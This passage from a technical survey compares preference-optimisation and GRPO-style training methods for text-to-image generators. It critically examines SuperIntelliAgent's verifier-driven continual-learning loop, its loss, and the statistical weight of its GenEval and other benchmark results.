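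The full DPO loss does not prevent both the winner's and the loser's errors from rising, because the logistic function scales both gradients equally and leaves the direction unchanged. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) says Diffusion-DPO aims to reduce the winner's error while increasing the loser's. But when Fu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO, both errors rose as the gap between them widened. With longer training, the pictures developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

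The remedy is to shrink the loser's gradient whenever it conflicts with the winner's. In the example above, multiplying it by 0.625 or less would keep the winner's error from rising. Standard Diffusion-DPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's Human Preference Score v2 from 0.2697 to 0.2743, while the version with this safeguard raised it to 0.2827. Compositional results changed less. A larger generator, Ovis-U1, scored 0.89 on GenEval before training, 0.88 after standard DPO and 0.89 with the safeguard. Ovis-U1 trained on a mixture of text-to-image and editing preferences, so its result is weak evidence about pairs chosen by checking conditions.

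A preference loss can omit the reference model if something else preserves the model's ability to generate the preferred images. *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (2024) builds its preference loss on the ordinary denoising loss, and warns that suppressing rejected images unconditionally can degrade the model. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, this method scored 0.2760, slightly above standard Diffusion-DPO, and each training step took 162 seconds instead of 183.

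### Scores as rewards

GRPO can train a generator as well as a verifier, and it uses every image in a group. The generator draws $G$ images for a prompt, and an image with reward $R_i$ receives an advantage, its distance from the group's average in standard deviations:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Training makes images with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose four images satisfy 2, 3, 3 and 4 of a prompt's five conditions. Under a binary verdict, all four fail, so every reward equals the average and there is no learning signal. If each image is instead scored by the fraction of conditions it satisfies, the scores are 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and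 1.4, so the generator can learn from the group even though no image satisfies all five conditions.

If one image is perfect, the binary verdict does provide a signal, but a cruder one:

| Conditions met | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from binary verdicts | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| Advantage from graded scores | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

With binary verdicts, training makes a failed image that meets four conditions less likely by the same amount as one that meets two. Larger groups make empty signals less common, but they help little with the hardest prompts. A group of 24 contains no passing image only 0.5 per cent of the time if one image in five passes, but 79 per cent of the time if one in a hundred does.

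Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences. A group in which three images meet 23 of 25 conditions and one meets 24 has the same advantages as a group in which three meet none and one meets all 25. On long prompts, a single mistaken answer from the verifier can therefore produce a full-sized update.

Liu and colleagues had to change how the generator samples before they could apply GRPO to it. A flow-matching generator normally follows a fixed course from its starting noise, so its steps have no probabilities to raise or lower. They added random noise at each step and corrected the velocity so that the overall distribution of pictures stayed the same. Each step then draws from a Gaussian distribution, and its probability is easy to compute. Flow-GRPO maximises:

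$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\min\big(\rho_t^iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\|p_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_t^i$ is the probability of a denoising step under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the image. Clipping removes any gain in the objective from moving this ratio beyond $1\pm\varepsilon$ in the rewarded direction, which limits how much the generator learns from one batch. For training, Liu and colleagues generated images in 10 steps instead of 40. The images were rougher, but training ran more than four times faster and reached the same reward.

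They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts built from GenEval's templates, with GenEval's detector and rules as the verifier. The rewards included partial credit, so an image with five giraffes instead of four received $1-1/4=0.75$. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95. The position score improved most, from 0.24 to 0.99, while attribute binding rose from 0.52 to 0.86. The test prompts were new, but the same detector and rules produced both the rewards and the test scores.

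The KL penalty here is the squared distance between the next steps predicted by the generator and by the reference, divided by twice the variance of the added noise. The GenEval score reached 0.95 with or without the penalty. The penalty made training take longer, but a separate measure of image quality fell only from 4.07 to 4.01 with it, compared with 2.77 without it. Two generators with the same verifier score can thus differ greatly in which of their other qualities they have kept. Liu and colleagues also found that stopping the unpenalised run early was not an adequate substitute for the penalty, since the penalised run reached the same reward with better images.

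The method of Zheng and colleagues, DiffusionNFT, avoids step probabilities altogether. It takes finished images, adds noise to them as in ordinary training, and minimises:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|v^+-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v^--v\|^2\big]$$

$$v^+=(1-b)\,v_{\mathrm{old}}+b\,v_\theta,\qquad v^-=(1+b)\,v_{\mathrm{old}}-b\,v_\theta$$

Here $v$ is the correct velocity for the image, $v_\theta$ is the generator's prediction, $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the prediction of a slightly older copy, and $b$ is a chosen constant. The first term moves the generator towards an image, and the second uses a mirrored prediction to move it away. The weight $r$ is the image's score relative to its group, rescaled to between 0 and 1. For the four images above, a scaling constant of 0.2 gives $r$ values of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. At the start of training, the pull towards each image is proportional to $2r-1$, or −1, 0, 0 and 1, much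 like GRPO's advantages. Both terms are squared errors with non-negative weights, so the loss cannot fall below zero, whereas a plain difference of errors can fall without limit.

DiffusionNFT raised the same generator's GenEval score to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, whereas Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The reported starting score of 0.24 was measured without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the prompt's influence during sampling. With guidance, the generator scores 0.63 before fine-tuning, so the reported gain is exaggerated. DiffusionNFT's objective has no penalty for moving away from the original generator. The comparison copy follows the generator during training, so it limits how fast the generator changes but not how far it moves from the original.

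Liu and colleagues compared the update rules using the same group size for each. Flow-GRPO did best, followed by DPO on freshly drawn images. Ordinary fine-tuning with images weighted by reward brought no improvement over time. DPO uses only the best and worst images in each group, however, so the ranking partly reflects how much data each rule uses. They also found that very small values of $\beta$ could make DPO training collapse. Flow-GRPO has since become a common starting point. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) surveys its many variants for text-to-image generation, and *JoyAI-Image* (2026) uses it with separate reward models for beauty and for fit with the prompt.

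### Passing gradients through the verifier

GRPO needs only the score, which can come from any kind of verifier. If the score is a differentiable function of the pixels, training can also use its gradient. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, call this approach DRaFT. Its objective is the expected reward of the finished image:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[r(\mathrm{sample}(\theta,c,x_T),\,c)\big],\qquad \nabla_\theta r=\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}$$

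The sampling process turns starting noise $x_T$ into an image $x_0$. The first factor of the gradient is how the reward would change with each pixel, and the second is how each pixel depends on the weights. Computing the second factor means working backward through the denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. Clark and colleagues reduced memory use by training only LoRA adapters and recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. Going back through all 50 steps could also produce very large, unstable gradients. Going back through only the last few steps worked better, and using only the last step was the most compute-efficient.

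DRaFT maximised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement learning method. Its objective has no KL penalty, and with continued training the generators produced very similar high-scoring pictures.

A verifier that counts yes-or-no answers is unsuitable because a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the count, so the gradient is zero. The verifier would have to provide a confidence $s_i$ for each condition. If the reward is the mean of these confidences, its gradient is the average of their gradients, and the gradients for the keys and the chickens can affect different pixels. If the reward is the lowest confidence, only the condition with that confidence contributes. A verifier available only through an online service, such as GPT-4o-mini, usually provides no gradients.

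Zheng and colleagues argue that high memory use and unstable gradients limit this approach to the last, least noisy steps. By then the number and arrangement of objects are usually settled. The generator uses the same weights at every step, so training can still affect composition, but the gradient contains no direct information about how the earlier steps should change.

### How much of the itemised feedback survives

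For the four images that satisfy 2, 3, 3 and 4 of five conditions, the training signals are as follows:

| Training signal | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only images that pass | Unused | Unused | Unused | Unused |
| DPO on the best and worst | Loser | Unused | Unused | Winner |
| GRPO with binary verdicts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO with graded scores | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
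| *CompAlign*'s labels | Lose | Win | Win | Win |

None of these signals shows which condition an image failed. The two images in the middle may have failed for different reasons, but each method treats them alike. A preference pair can also reward a fault. For example, the prompt about three black keys, four chickens and a fabric blanket might produce one image with the right keys but five chickens, and another with four chickens but only two keys, both white. The first meets six of the seven conditions and the second meets five, so the first wins. DPO then makes the whole winning image more likely relative to the other, including its fifth chicken. Pairs that differ in a single condition would avoid this problem, although the images would probably still differ in irrelevant ways, such as lighting.

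A written critique doesn't enter any of these losses. It can affect training if the generator redraws the image in response, but only by changing which images are available to compare.

*CompAlign* labels images individually instead of in pairs. GPT-4o-mini answers questions about each image, which is labeled a "win" if the share of correct elements exceeds 0.5 and a "lose" otherwise. Training makes the generator more likely than the reference model to produce wins and less likely to produce losses. The paper calls these preferences adjustable because developers can change the threshold. The labels don't record how good an image is beyond win or lose, so one that meets three of five conditions counts as much as one that meets all five. Binary labels make data easier to collect, but they discard more of the information in the verifier's answers than a graded reward would.

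The method raised the average share of correct elements on held-out prompts from 43.3 to 46.9 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 46.3 to 53.1 per cent for Stable Diffusion 2. However, Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 34.8 to 31.0 per cent on coloured objects. The same scoring method produced the training labels and the test results. The training images also included pictures from DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which both score above 80 per cent on this benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from imitating stronger generators. The reported comparisons do not separate this from the effect of the labels.

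Another option is to keep several rewards separate for longer. *APE* (2026) uses a variant of GRPO that computes an advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages up. One could treat each condition as a separate reward. Suppose all four images in the example meet conditions A and B, the second and fourth meet C, only the fourth meets D, and only the third meets E. The summed advantages, before a final rescaling, are −2.15, −0.15, 0.15 and 2.15. The third image now ranks slightly above the second because it meets a condition that no other image meets. Each image still gets one number that applies to everything in it. *APE* also trains a prompt rewriter rather than the generator, so its results do not show how well this would work for images.

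Other methods divide the credit within an image. *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) computes the gradient of the reward at each position in the compressed image and uses it to scale the advantage there, so regions that affect the reward more receive larger updates. This requires a differentiable reward. For generators that build images from tokens, *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the generator's predictions for each token under a positive and a negative prompt, and gives more credit to tokens whose predictions differ more. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) divides the credit among denoising steps instead, rewarding each step for the improvement it brings.

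These methods make the updates more selective but don't use the verifier's separate answers. A region can receive a large update because the overall score is sensitive to it, even if the object there isn't at fault. Using those answers too would require computing a separate map for each failed condition, which would probably have the same difficulty with missing objects as ImageDoctor's heatmaps.

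## How does a generator keep learning from a verifier, and what did the SuperIntelliAgent test show?

A generator that learns continually needs a steady supply of new training data. SuperIntelliAgent, which Lin and colleagues introduced in November 2025, produces this data as it is used. The generator makes several attempts at an image for each prompt, a verifier judges them, and the system turns failed and accepted attempts into preference pairs. Training updates only the generator's LoRA adapters, and the verifier stays fixed. Most of the team works at vicino.ai, which also runs the system in its own product.

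### One prompt's path through the loop

The verifier's instructions include the prompt about three black keys, four chickens and a fabric blanket as a worked example, with the same seven conditions listed earlier. Under the published algorithm, that prompt might go through the loop as follows:

1. The verifier lists the seven conditions.
2. The generator draws a first image from the prompt alone. It shows two black keys, four chickens and no blanket. The verifier's confidence is low for the number of keys and for both conditions about the blanket, so the image fails.
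3. The verifier writes a critique, such as "add one key and a fabric blanket", and the generator draws again from the prompt and the critique. The second image has the third key and the blanket but also a fifth chicken, so it fails too.
4. After another critique, the third image passes. If five images in a row had failed, the system would have discarded them all.
5. The system pairs the accepted image with each earlier failure. This gives two preference pairs, with the third image as the winner in both.
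6. The pairs enter a replay buffer, which also holds pairs from earlier prompts.
7. In the GenEval experiments, a burst of training follows every 32 prompts. It lasts 8 or 16 steps, each on two pairs from the buffer, and the updated generator handles the next prompts.

Both pairs use the original prompt, although the generator needed two critiques to produce the winner. Training therefore pushes it to produce images like the winner from that prompt alone. Lin and colleagues call the critiques within one prompt short-term memory and the trained weights long-term memory.

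Many prompts supply no pairs. If each attempt passes independently with probability $q$, a prompt supplies at least one pair with probability $(1-q)-(1-q)^5$, the chance that the first image fails minus the chance that all five do. That probability is 4 per cent when $q=0.01$, 53 per cent when $q$ is one third, and 10 per cent when $q=0.9$. Good critiques should improve the later attempts, but the loop still learns mostly from prompts of medium difficulty. On the hardest prompts, the generator learns nothing from an image that meets six of the seven conditions unless a later attempt meets all seven.

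A training burst can pause generation or run alongside it. If it runs alongside, the generator keeps producing images with its old weights until the new ones are ready. The design limits this lag to $K$ steps, but the paper gives no value for $K$. The buffer adds a longer delay, because a pair from the first batch of prompts records mistakes of the untrained generator that the current one may no longer make.

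As described in the paper, the buffer keeps every pair from the current run. Its rule is to keep only pairs that show progress from failure to success, but the algorithm creates no other kind. The paper gives no size limit or rule for discarding old pairs, so the buffer keeps growing. The generator can use it to train again on earlier prompts in the stream, but the buffer holds nothing from the generator's original training.

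### Differences between the design and the experiments

The paper gives three different rules for accepting an image. Suppose the verifier's confidences for the third image are 0.99, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.85, 0.99 and 0.95. The lowest, 0.85, is for the number of chickens.

| Rule | Place in the paper | Result for the third image |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence is at least $\tau$ | Algorithm | Passes only if $\tau$ is 0.85 or lower |
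| Average confidence is above 0.95 | Verifier's written instructions | Passes, with 0.96 |
| Overall score from 0 to 100 is high enough | Description of the experiments | Depends on the threshold |

The paper gives neither $\tau$ nor the threshold for the overall score. The verifier's instructions also specify a single average and a few written remarks, with no separate field for each condition, so nobody could check the average against its parts.

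The experiments add a filter that is not in the algorithm, which keeps a pair for training only if its two scores differ by at least 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the three images in the example score 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90, the system keeps the pair of the first and third images and drops the pair of the second and third. The filter removes doubtful comparisons, but also pairs that differ in one small detail, which would show the generator most precisely what to change.

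The published loss is the difference between denoising errors, $e_\theta(x^w)-e_\theta(x^l)$, which has no reference model and no lower limit. Lin and colleagues report using $\beta=0.5$ in every experiment, but $\beta$ does not appear in this loss. An earlier formula in the paper includes $\beta$ and keeps the logistic function, but omits the reference model. The experiments may have used that version.

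The paper also wrongly calls all three of its generators diffusion models, when only Stable Diffusion 1.5 is one. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Janus*, describe an autoregressive model that predicts an image token by token. Its images are 384 by 384 pixels and each token covers 16 by 16 pixels, so an image has $24\times24=576$ tokens, chosen from a codebook of 16,384. *Janus-Pro* (2025) keeps this design but enlarges the language model to 7 billion parameters, and *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) confirms that the larger version also uses an autoregressive transformer. These models do not predict noise, so the published loss cannot apply to them.

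The natural substitute is the token probabilities, which an autoregressive model can compute exactly. Without a reference, though, the logistic function works poorly. If the winner's tokens have log-probabilities averaging 0.1 higher than the loser's, the difference over 576 tokens is 57.6, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 28.8. The strength of the update is then $\sigma(-28.8)$, or about $3\times10^{-13}$, so the generator learns almost nothing from the pair. If the loser's tokens are more probable by the same amount, the update has almost full strength. Averaging over tokens instead of summing would give $\sigma(-0.05)$, or 0.49, and the logistic function would barely distinguish between pairs. The paper doesn't specify which of these the Janus experiments used, if any, so finding out would require checking the code. The Janus results are therefore evidence about the general loop, but provide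 little evidence about the published loss.

### The GenEval results and their uncertainty

Lin and colleagues report that the GenEval score rose from 58.41 to 69.62 per cent for Janus-1.3B and from 76.31 to 83.54 per cent for Janus-Pro-7B. All 24 category percentages for these two models correspond to whole numbers of prompts. With GenEval's usual four images per prompt, only about a quarter of them would be expected to do so, which means the scores almost certainly rest on one image per prompt. On that basis it is possible to recover the number of correct images and to estimate the uncertainty:

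| Category | Prompts | Janus-1.3B, correct images | Change in points (95% interval) | Janus-Pro-7B, correct images | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | 79 → 79 | 0 (−3 to 3) | 79 → 79 | 0 (−3 to 3) |
| Two object | 99 | 60 → 84 | 24 (12 to 36) | 82 → 92 | 10 (1 to 19) |
| Counting | 80 | 19 → 37 | 23 (8 to 37) | 44 → 57 | 16 (2 to 31) |
| Colours | 94 | 77 → 81 | 4 (−6 to 15) | 82 → 84 | 2 (−7 to 11) |
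| Position | 100 | 45 → 52 | 7 (−7 to 21) | 75 → 81 | 6 (−5 to 17) |
| Attribute binding | 100 | 43 → 52 | 9 (−5 to 23) | 60 → 69 | 9 (−4 to 22) |
| All | 553 | 323 → 385 | 11 (6 to 17) | 422 → 462 | 7 (3 to 12) |

Both overall gains are larger than chance variation between images would explain. Only counting and two-object prompts improved clearly, and they account for 42 of the 62 additional correct images for Janus-1.3B and 23 of the 40 for Janus-Pro-7B. Any one of the changes in colour, position and attribute binding could be noise, but all of them are positive in both models, so they are unlikely to all be noise.

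These intervals treat the images before and after training as independent samples, but both sets come from the same prompts. A list of which prompts changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, would allow a sharper test. However, the intervals also ignore variation between training runs. Another run would produce different images and pairs, and the paper gives only one result per model.

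Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows a similar pattern. Its counting score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 and its two-object score from 0.38 to 0.55, while its colour score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Its overall score rose from 0.43 to 0.53. The paper's text gives the starting overall score as 0.06, but that is the attribute-binding score in its table, so the text greatly overstates the gain. The overall scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 match GenEval's average of six categories, while those for the Janus models are the share of all prompts the model got right. Using GenEval's average for the Janus models would make little difference, with Janus-1.3B going from 58.8 to 70.0 and Janus-Pro-7B from 76.5 to 83.7.

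The starting scores are plausible, since the 58.41 per cent for Janus here is close to the 61 per cent that Wu and colleagues measured themselves. This suggests that GenEval's usual object detector did the scoring, although the SuperIntelliAgent paper describes the benchmark differently.

### Smaller gains on the other benchmarks

The improvements on DPG-Bench and T2I-CompBench were much smaller:

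| Generator and benchmark | Gain in points | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-1.3B on DPG-Bench | 1.48 | 83.09 | 84.57 |
| Janus-1.3B on T2I-CompBench | 2.27 | 52.43 | 54.70 |
| Janus-Pro-7B on DPG-Bench | 1.22 | 87.13 | 88.35 |
| Janus-Pro-7B on T2I-CompBench | 1.48 | 60.61 | 62.09 |

The paper does not report how much scores vary between prompts, so a confidence interval cannot be calculated. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the 95 per cent margin would be about 1.7 points for the 1,065 prompts of DPG-Bench and 2.2 points for the 640 prompts from T2I-CompBench. Three of the four gains would fall within those margins, and the fourth, 2.27 points, would barely exceed its margin.

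The scoring also departs from the usual procedures. For DPG-Bench, Lin and colleagues report using a BLIP-based scorer instead of the usual mPLUG-large. For T2I-CompBench, they report a BLIP score across all eight sub-categories, although the benchmark uses BLIP only for colour, shape and texture. The before-and-after comparison may still be fair, but the scores aren't comparable with those in other papers.

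### How much data the system used

Lin and colleagues present the small number of training examples as an advantage. On DPG-Bench, for instance, they report that only 32 of the 1,065 prompts, about 3 per cent, contributed to the training of Janus-1.3B. The same run produced 241 preference pairs. Five attempts can yield at most four pairs, so 32 prompts could supply no more than 128. Dividing each run's pairs by four gives the smallest number of prompts that could have produced them:

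| Run | Prompts in the stream | Pairs | Minimum number of contributing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, Janus-1.3B | 553 | 380 | 95 |
| GenEval, Janus-Pro-7B | 553 | 213 | 54 |
| DPG-Bench, Janus-1.3B | 1,065 | 241 | 61 |
| DPG-Bench, Janus-Pro-7B | 1,065 | 168 | 42 |
| T2I-CompBench, Janus-1.3B | 640 | 499 | 125 |
| T2I-CompBench, Janus-Pro-7B | 640 | 382 | 96 |

The paper gives a figure of about 4 per cent for T2I-CompBench, or some 26 prompts, but 499 pairs would need at least 125 prompts. The amount of data is still small, but several times larger than these percentages imply.

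The number of training bursts is also hard to reconcile with the schedule. One burst after every 32 prompts would give 20 bursts on T2I-CompBench, but the paper reports 29 for Janus-1.3B. On GenEval it reports 10, fewer than the 17 the schedule allows, perhaps because some groups of prompts produced no pairs. Ten bursts of eight steps, with two pairs per step, use at most 160 pairs, so more than half of the 380 GenEval pairs would never have been used in training. If those figures are right, the whole 11-point gain came from 80 small weight updates. Such a short run may explain why a loss with no lower limit did no visible damage.

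### What the scores might measure

All the prompts came from the benchmarks' test sets. Lin and colleagues say "a single pass over the evaluation dataset" is enough, and they consider the lack of a separate training set a merit. They also say the system generates images for each prompt, trains on them and never returns to that prompt except through the buffer. It is unclear from this which images received the final scores, and that affects how to interpret the results.

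If the trained generator produced a new image for every prompt at the end, the scores measure its performance on prompts it had already trained on. The paper's captions support this reading, since they refer to images "produced after continual training".

The test is fairer if the scores come from the first image drawn for each prompt during the pass, because the generator had not yet trained on that prompt. The average score would then cover the generator at different stages of training, and the first 32 images would come from the original generator.

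If the scores come from the images the loop finally accepted, they reflect the effect of retrying with a critique as well as any learning, so the gains could be large even if training had no effect.

Simple controls would distinguish between these explanations. Testing on held-out prompts would show whether the generator had learned something general. Running the loop without weight updates would show how much of the improvement comes from retrying. Retesting the generator at the end on early kinds of prompts, and on unrelated ones, would measure forgetting. The paper reports none of these tests. Its examples of improved images, such as a carrot that no longer merges with a laptop, cannot distinguish between the explanations either, because the paper does not say how the team chose them.

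The company's Vicino Creator Suite makes images, 3D assets and video. Lin and colleagues report that three days of continual use improved its semantic alignment by 12.6 per cent and realism preference by 9.8 per cent on internal tests resembling GenEval, but they give no margin of error and no number of users, prompts or images. Users can also mark faults and choose the images they prefer, and training gives these choices priority, so some of the improvement may come from human feedback. The paper also outlines a version in which many devices train their own adapters and a server averages the changes, but reports no experiment with it.

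### Gains on prompts outside the training set

Later work with one of the same generators gives an idea of the effect of practice on the test prompts. *Meta-TTRL* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also updates weights while a model works through a benchmark's prompts. It uses unified models, which can both draw images and answer questions about them, so a frozen copy of the model serves as the verifier. This copy writes yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes, counts, positions, other relations and style. The confidence for each question is the probability of the right answer divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no".

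The reward for an image is the geometric mean of its $M$ confidences:

$$r=\exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log s_m\right)$$

If six confidences are 0.99 and the seventh is 0.05, the geometric mean is 0.65, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary mean and 0.05 for the minimum. One clear failure lowers the reward more than it would under an ordinary average, but the other six conditions still count. GRPO then uses the rewards to update the generator, with a KL penalty. Unlike SuperIntelliAgent, this system can learn from a group of images in which none is fully correct.

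Tan and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-7B on the prompts of one benchmark at a time and tested it on the others as well. The gains in points were:

| Training prompts from | T2I-CompBench++ | TIIF-Bench | DPG-Bench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench++ | 13.65 | 3.03 | 0.79 | 3.34 |
| TIIF-Bench | 5.19 | 5.40 | 0.48 | 1.60 |
| DPG-Bench | 3.68 | 1.03 | 1.83 | 0.65 |

TIIF-Bench is another test of how well images follow instructions. On each of the three benchmarks used for training, the gain from training on its own prompts was 1.8 to 5.2 times as large as the gain from training on another benchmark's prompts. This ratio combines the effect of seeing the exact test prompts with the effect of seeing many others of the same kind. Separating the two would require testing on new prompts from the same benchmark.

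The GenEval column is the most relevant to SuperIntelliAgent. The same generator gained between 0.65 and 3.34 points without training on GenEval's prompts, whereas Lin and colleagues report a gain of 7.23 points with such training. The methods differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but the comparison suggests that a good part of the 7.23 points would not carry over to unfamiliar prompts. Some of the gain probably would, since the three unified models that Tan's team tested improved on GenEval in all nine combinations of model and training prompts.

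The two teams also report different DPG-Bench scores for Janus-Pro-7B before training. Tan and colleagues measured 83.84, while the SuperIntelliAgent paper gives 87.13. This 3.29-point difference is more than twice the gain that the SuperIntelliAgent paper reports, so scoring choices affect the scores here more than training does.

SuperIntelliAgent relies on a strong outside verifier, but Tan and colleagues found that such a verifier can work less well than the generator's own judgements. When they replaced Janus-Pro-7B's judgements with those of Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger vision-language model, the generator did worse on six of eight sub-categories of T2I-CompBench++ and about equally well on the other two. They argue that feedback works best when it matches what the generator is able to learn. This may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because it changed both the questions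 and the scoring at once.

### Separating learning from retrying

A verifier's critique can improve the next image without any change to the generator's weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect separately in *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation*. Their agent runs on the language model GPT-5.6 Terra. It turns a prompt into at most ten yes-or-no questions, checks each image against them and rewrites the prompt, for up to five attempts. It can also keep a small library of written advice from earlier tasks, which they call skills.

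The method for moving these gains into the weights, D-OPCD, doesn't use preference pairs. For each original prompt $q$, the system stores the rewritten prompt $p$ that produced the best image. It then runs two copies of the generator. The student receives only $q$, and the teacher receives both $q$ and $p$. The student begins with noise and draws its own image in four steps. At each step $k$, with the unfinished image $x_k$, training moves the student's predicted velocity towards the teacher's:

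$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}\big\|v_{\text{student}}(x_k,q)-v_{\text{teacher}}(x_k,q,p)\big\|^2\right]$$

The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's. If the agent rewrites the prompt about keys and chickens to describe each key and its position, the student learns to behave as though it had received that description. SuperIntelliAgent has a similar aim but trains on the finished image. An image may be accepted partly because of a lucky draw and partly because of the critique, and D-OPCD avoids learning from the luck.

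The team split GenEval into 276 prompts for training, 83 for choosing between versions and 194 for the final test. The test scores were:

| Generator | No agent | Agent with retries | Agent with retries and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.22 | 83.51 | 87.63 |
| After D-OPCD | 81.28 | 86.08 | 91.75 |

Retrying alone gave the original generator 5.3 points. That is not far from the 7.2 points SuperIntelliAgent reports for Janus-Pro-7B, although that test used a different generator and verifier. If the SuperIntelliAgent scores include images from the loop, retrying could account for most of the gain.

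The 3.1-point gain from training is uncertain, because with 194 prompts and one image for each, its margin of error is about 8 points. Other tests give stronger evidence. The average over four benchmarks rose from 60.52 to 65.09. On T2I-CompBench++, which was not used for training or for choosing a version, the generator trained on GenEval's prompts improved from 77.45 to 81.61 on colour and from 32.32 to 36.19 on positions, with almost no change in shape or texture. Versions trained on prompts that test knowledge or reasoning scored close to the original on this benchmark. What a generator learns therefore seems to depend on the kind of prompt it is trained on.

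In another control, the teacher received a rewritten prompt from a different task. The GenEval score fell to 74.50, below the original generator's score, so the gain depended on the content of the rewritten prompts rather than on extra training itself.

Wang and colleagues also tested a standard Diffusion-DPO loss with a frozen reference model, the method closest to SuperIntelliAgent's. In each training pair, the agent's image was the winner and an image generated directly from the original prompt was the loser. GenEval fell from 78.22 to 77.56, well within the margin of error, while the average over four benchmarks rose by 1.66 points. These results are weak evidence against learning from pairs, because many of the pairs were probably poor. In a separate check scored by the agent's verifier, the agent's image met more conditions than the direct one in only 43 of the 276 GenEval tasks. SuperIntelliAgent's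 rule, which accepts only a change from failure to success, would have excluded most of the rest.

D-OPCD shows that a generator can absorb part of what an agent learns from a verifier's feedback. It made only one weight update, after the agent had finished its tasks, so it does not test a generator that keeps changing. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) also gives a teacher copy extra text, and it uses one model in every role. The model draws an image, criticises it and revises the prompt, and the teacher then uses the revised prompt to guide the student.

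Other systems with similar names don't train the image generator. *PEvolve* (2026) uses feedback on images to improve written rules for rewriting prompts and keeps all weights frozen. *GenEvolve* (2026) trains only the agent that plans the work and chooses the references. So their results can't show whether repeated updates help or harm a generator.

### Repeating the update

Evidence about repeated updates comes from charts, where a program can check the training images. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains BAGEL, a model that draws, reads images and writes code, in three rounds. In each round the model draws charts and answers questions about them to find its own faults. It then writes plotting programs for charts that target those faults. Fixed code runs the programs, checks each chart against its specification and keeps only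 the correct ones as training images. The verifier's judgement is therefore used to choose what the model practises, not to check whether the training images are correct.

The team compared this system with several reduced versions. The table gives the percentage of questions about the charts that each version satisfied after two rounds, or after an equal amount of training:

| Training | BasicChartBench | StructT2IBench charts |
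|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 11.0 |
| More training on the original data | 27.3 | 11.5 |
| Checked charts, spread evenly over all types | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Checked charts, aimed at the first model's faults | 31.1 | 24.1 |
| Checked charts, aimed at the current model's faults | 30.8 | 25.3 |

Most of the improvement came from having correct charts to learn from. Finding the model's faults added 0.5 to 1.7 points. Looking for faults again after the first update raised one score by 1.2 points and lowered the other by 0.3. A third round brought the full system to 31.7 and 26.7. Repeated updates can therefore keep improving a model, but here up-to-date feedback mattered much less than reliable training images. SuperIntelliAgent has no comparable source of correct images, since a learned verifier both finds the faults and approves the result.

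The chart team also measured abilities outside the training task after every round. The GenEval score rose slightly, from 82.9 to 84.6, but the score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, fell in every round, from 52.1 to 48.9. Testing only image generation would not have revealed that decline.

The model also became more lenient in judging its own charts. By its own reading, the share of requirements they met rose from 41.5 to 53.0 per cent over two rounds, while a separate, fixed judge measured a rise from 38.9 to 44.2 per cent. The program checks kept this leniency from affecting the training images. SuperIntelliAgent's verifier is frozen, so it cannot become more lenient in this way, but the generator may still learn to produce images that the verifier wrongly accepts.

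When a model trains on its own output, each update also changes the material for the next one. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) isolates this effect in language models. In the ordinary condition, a model writes text, trains on it and then writes more with the updated weights. In the control, the original model writes all the text while a separate copy trains on it. The learning model trains on generated text equally often in both conditions, but in the control it showed almost none of the excess change. An equivalent test of SuperIntelliAgent would have the original Janus draw every image while a second copy trained on the pairs. A larger change is not necessarily harmful, since training on real text in the same experiments changed the model even more and improved its predictions.

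## When does verifier feedback improve compositional faithfulness?

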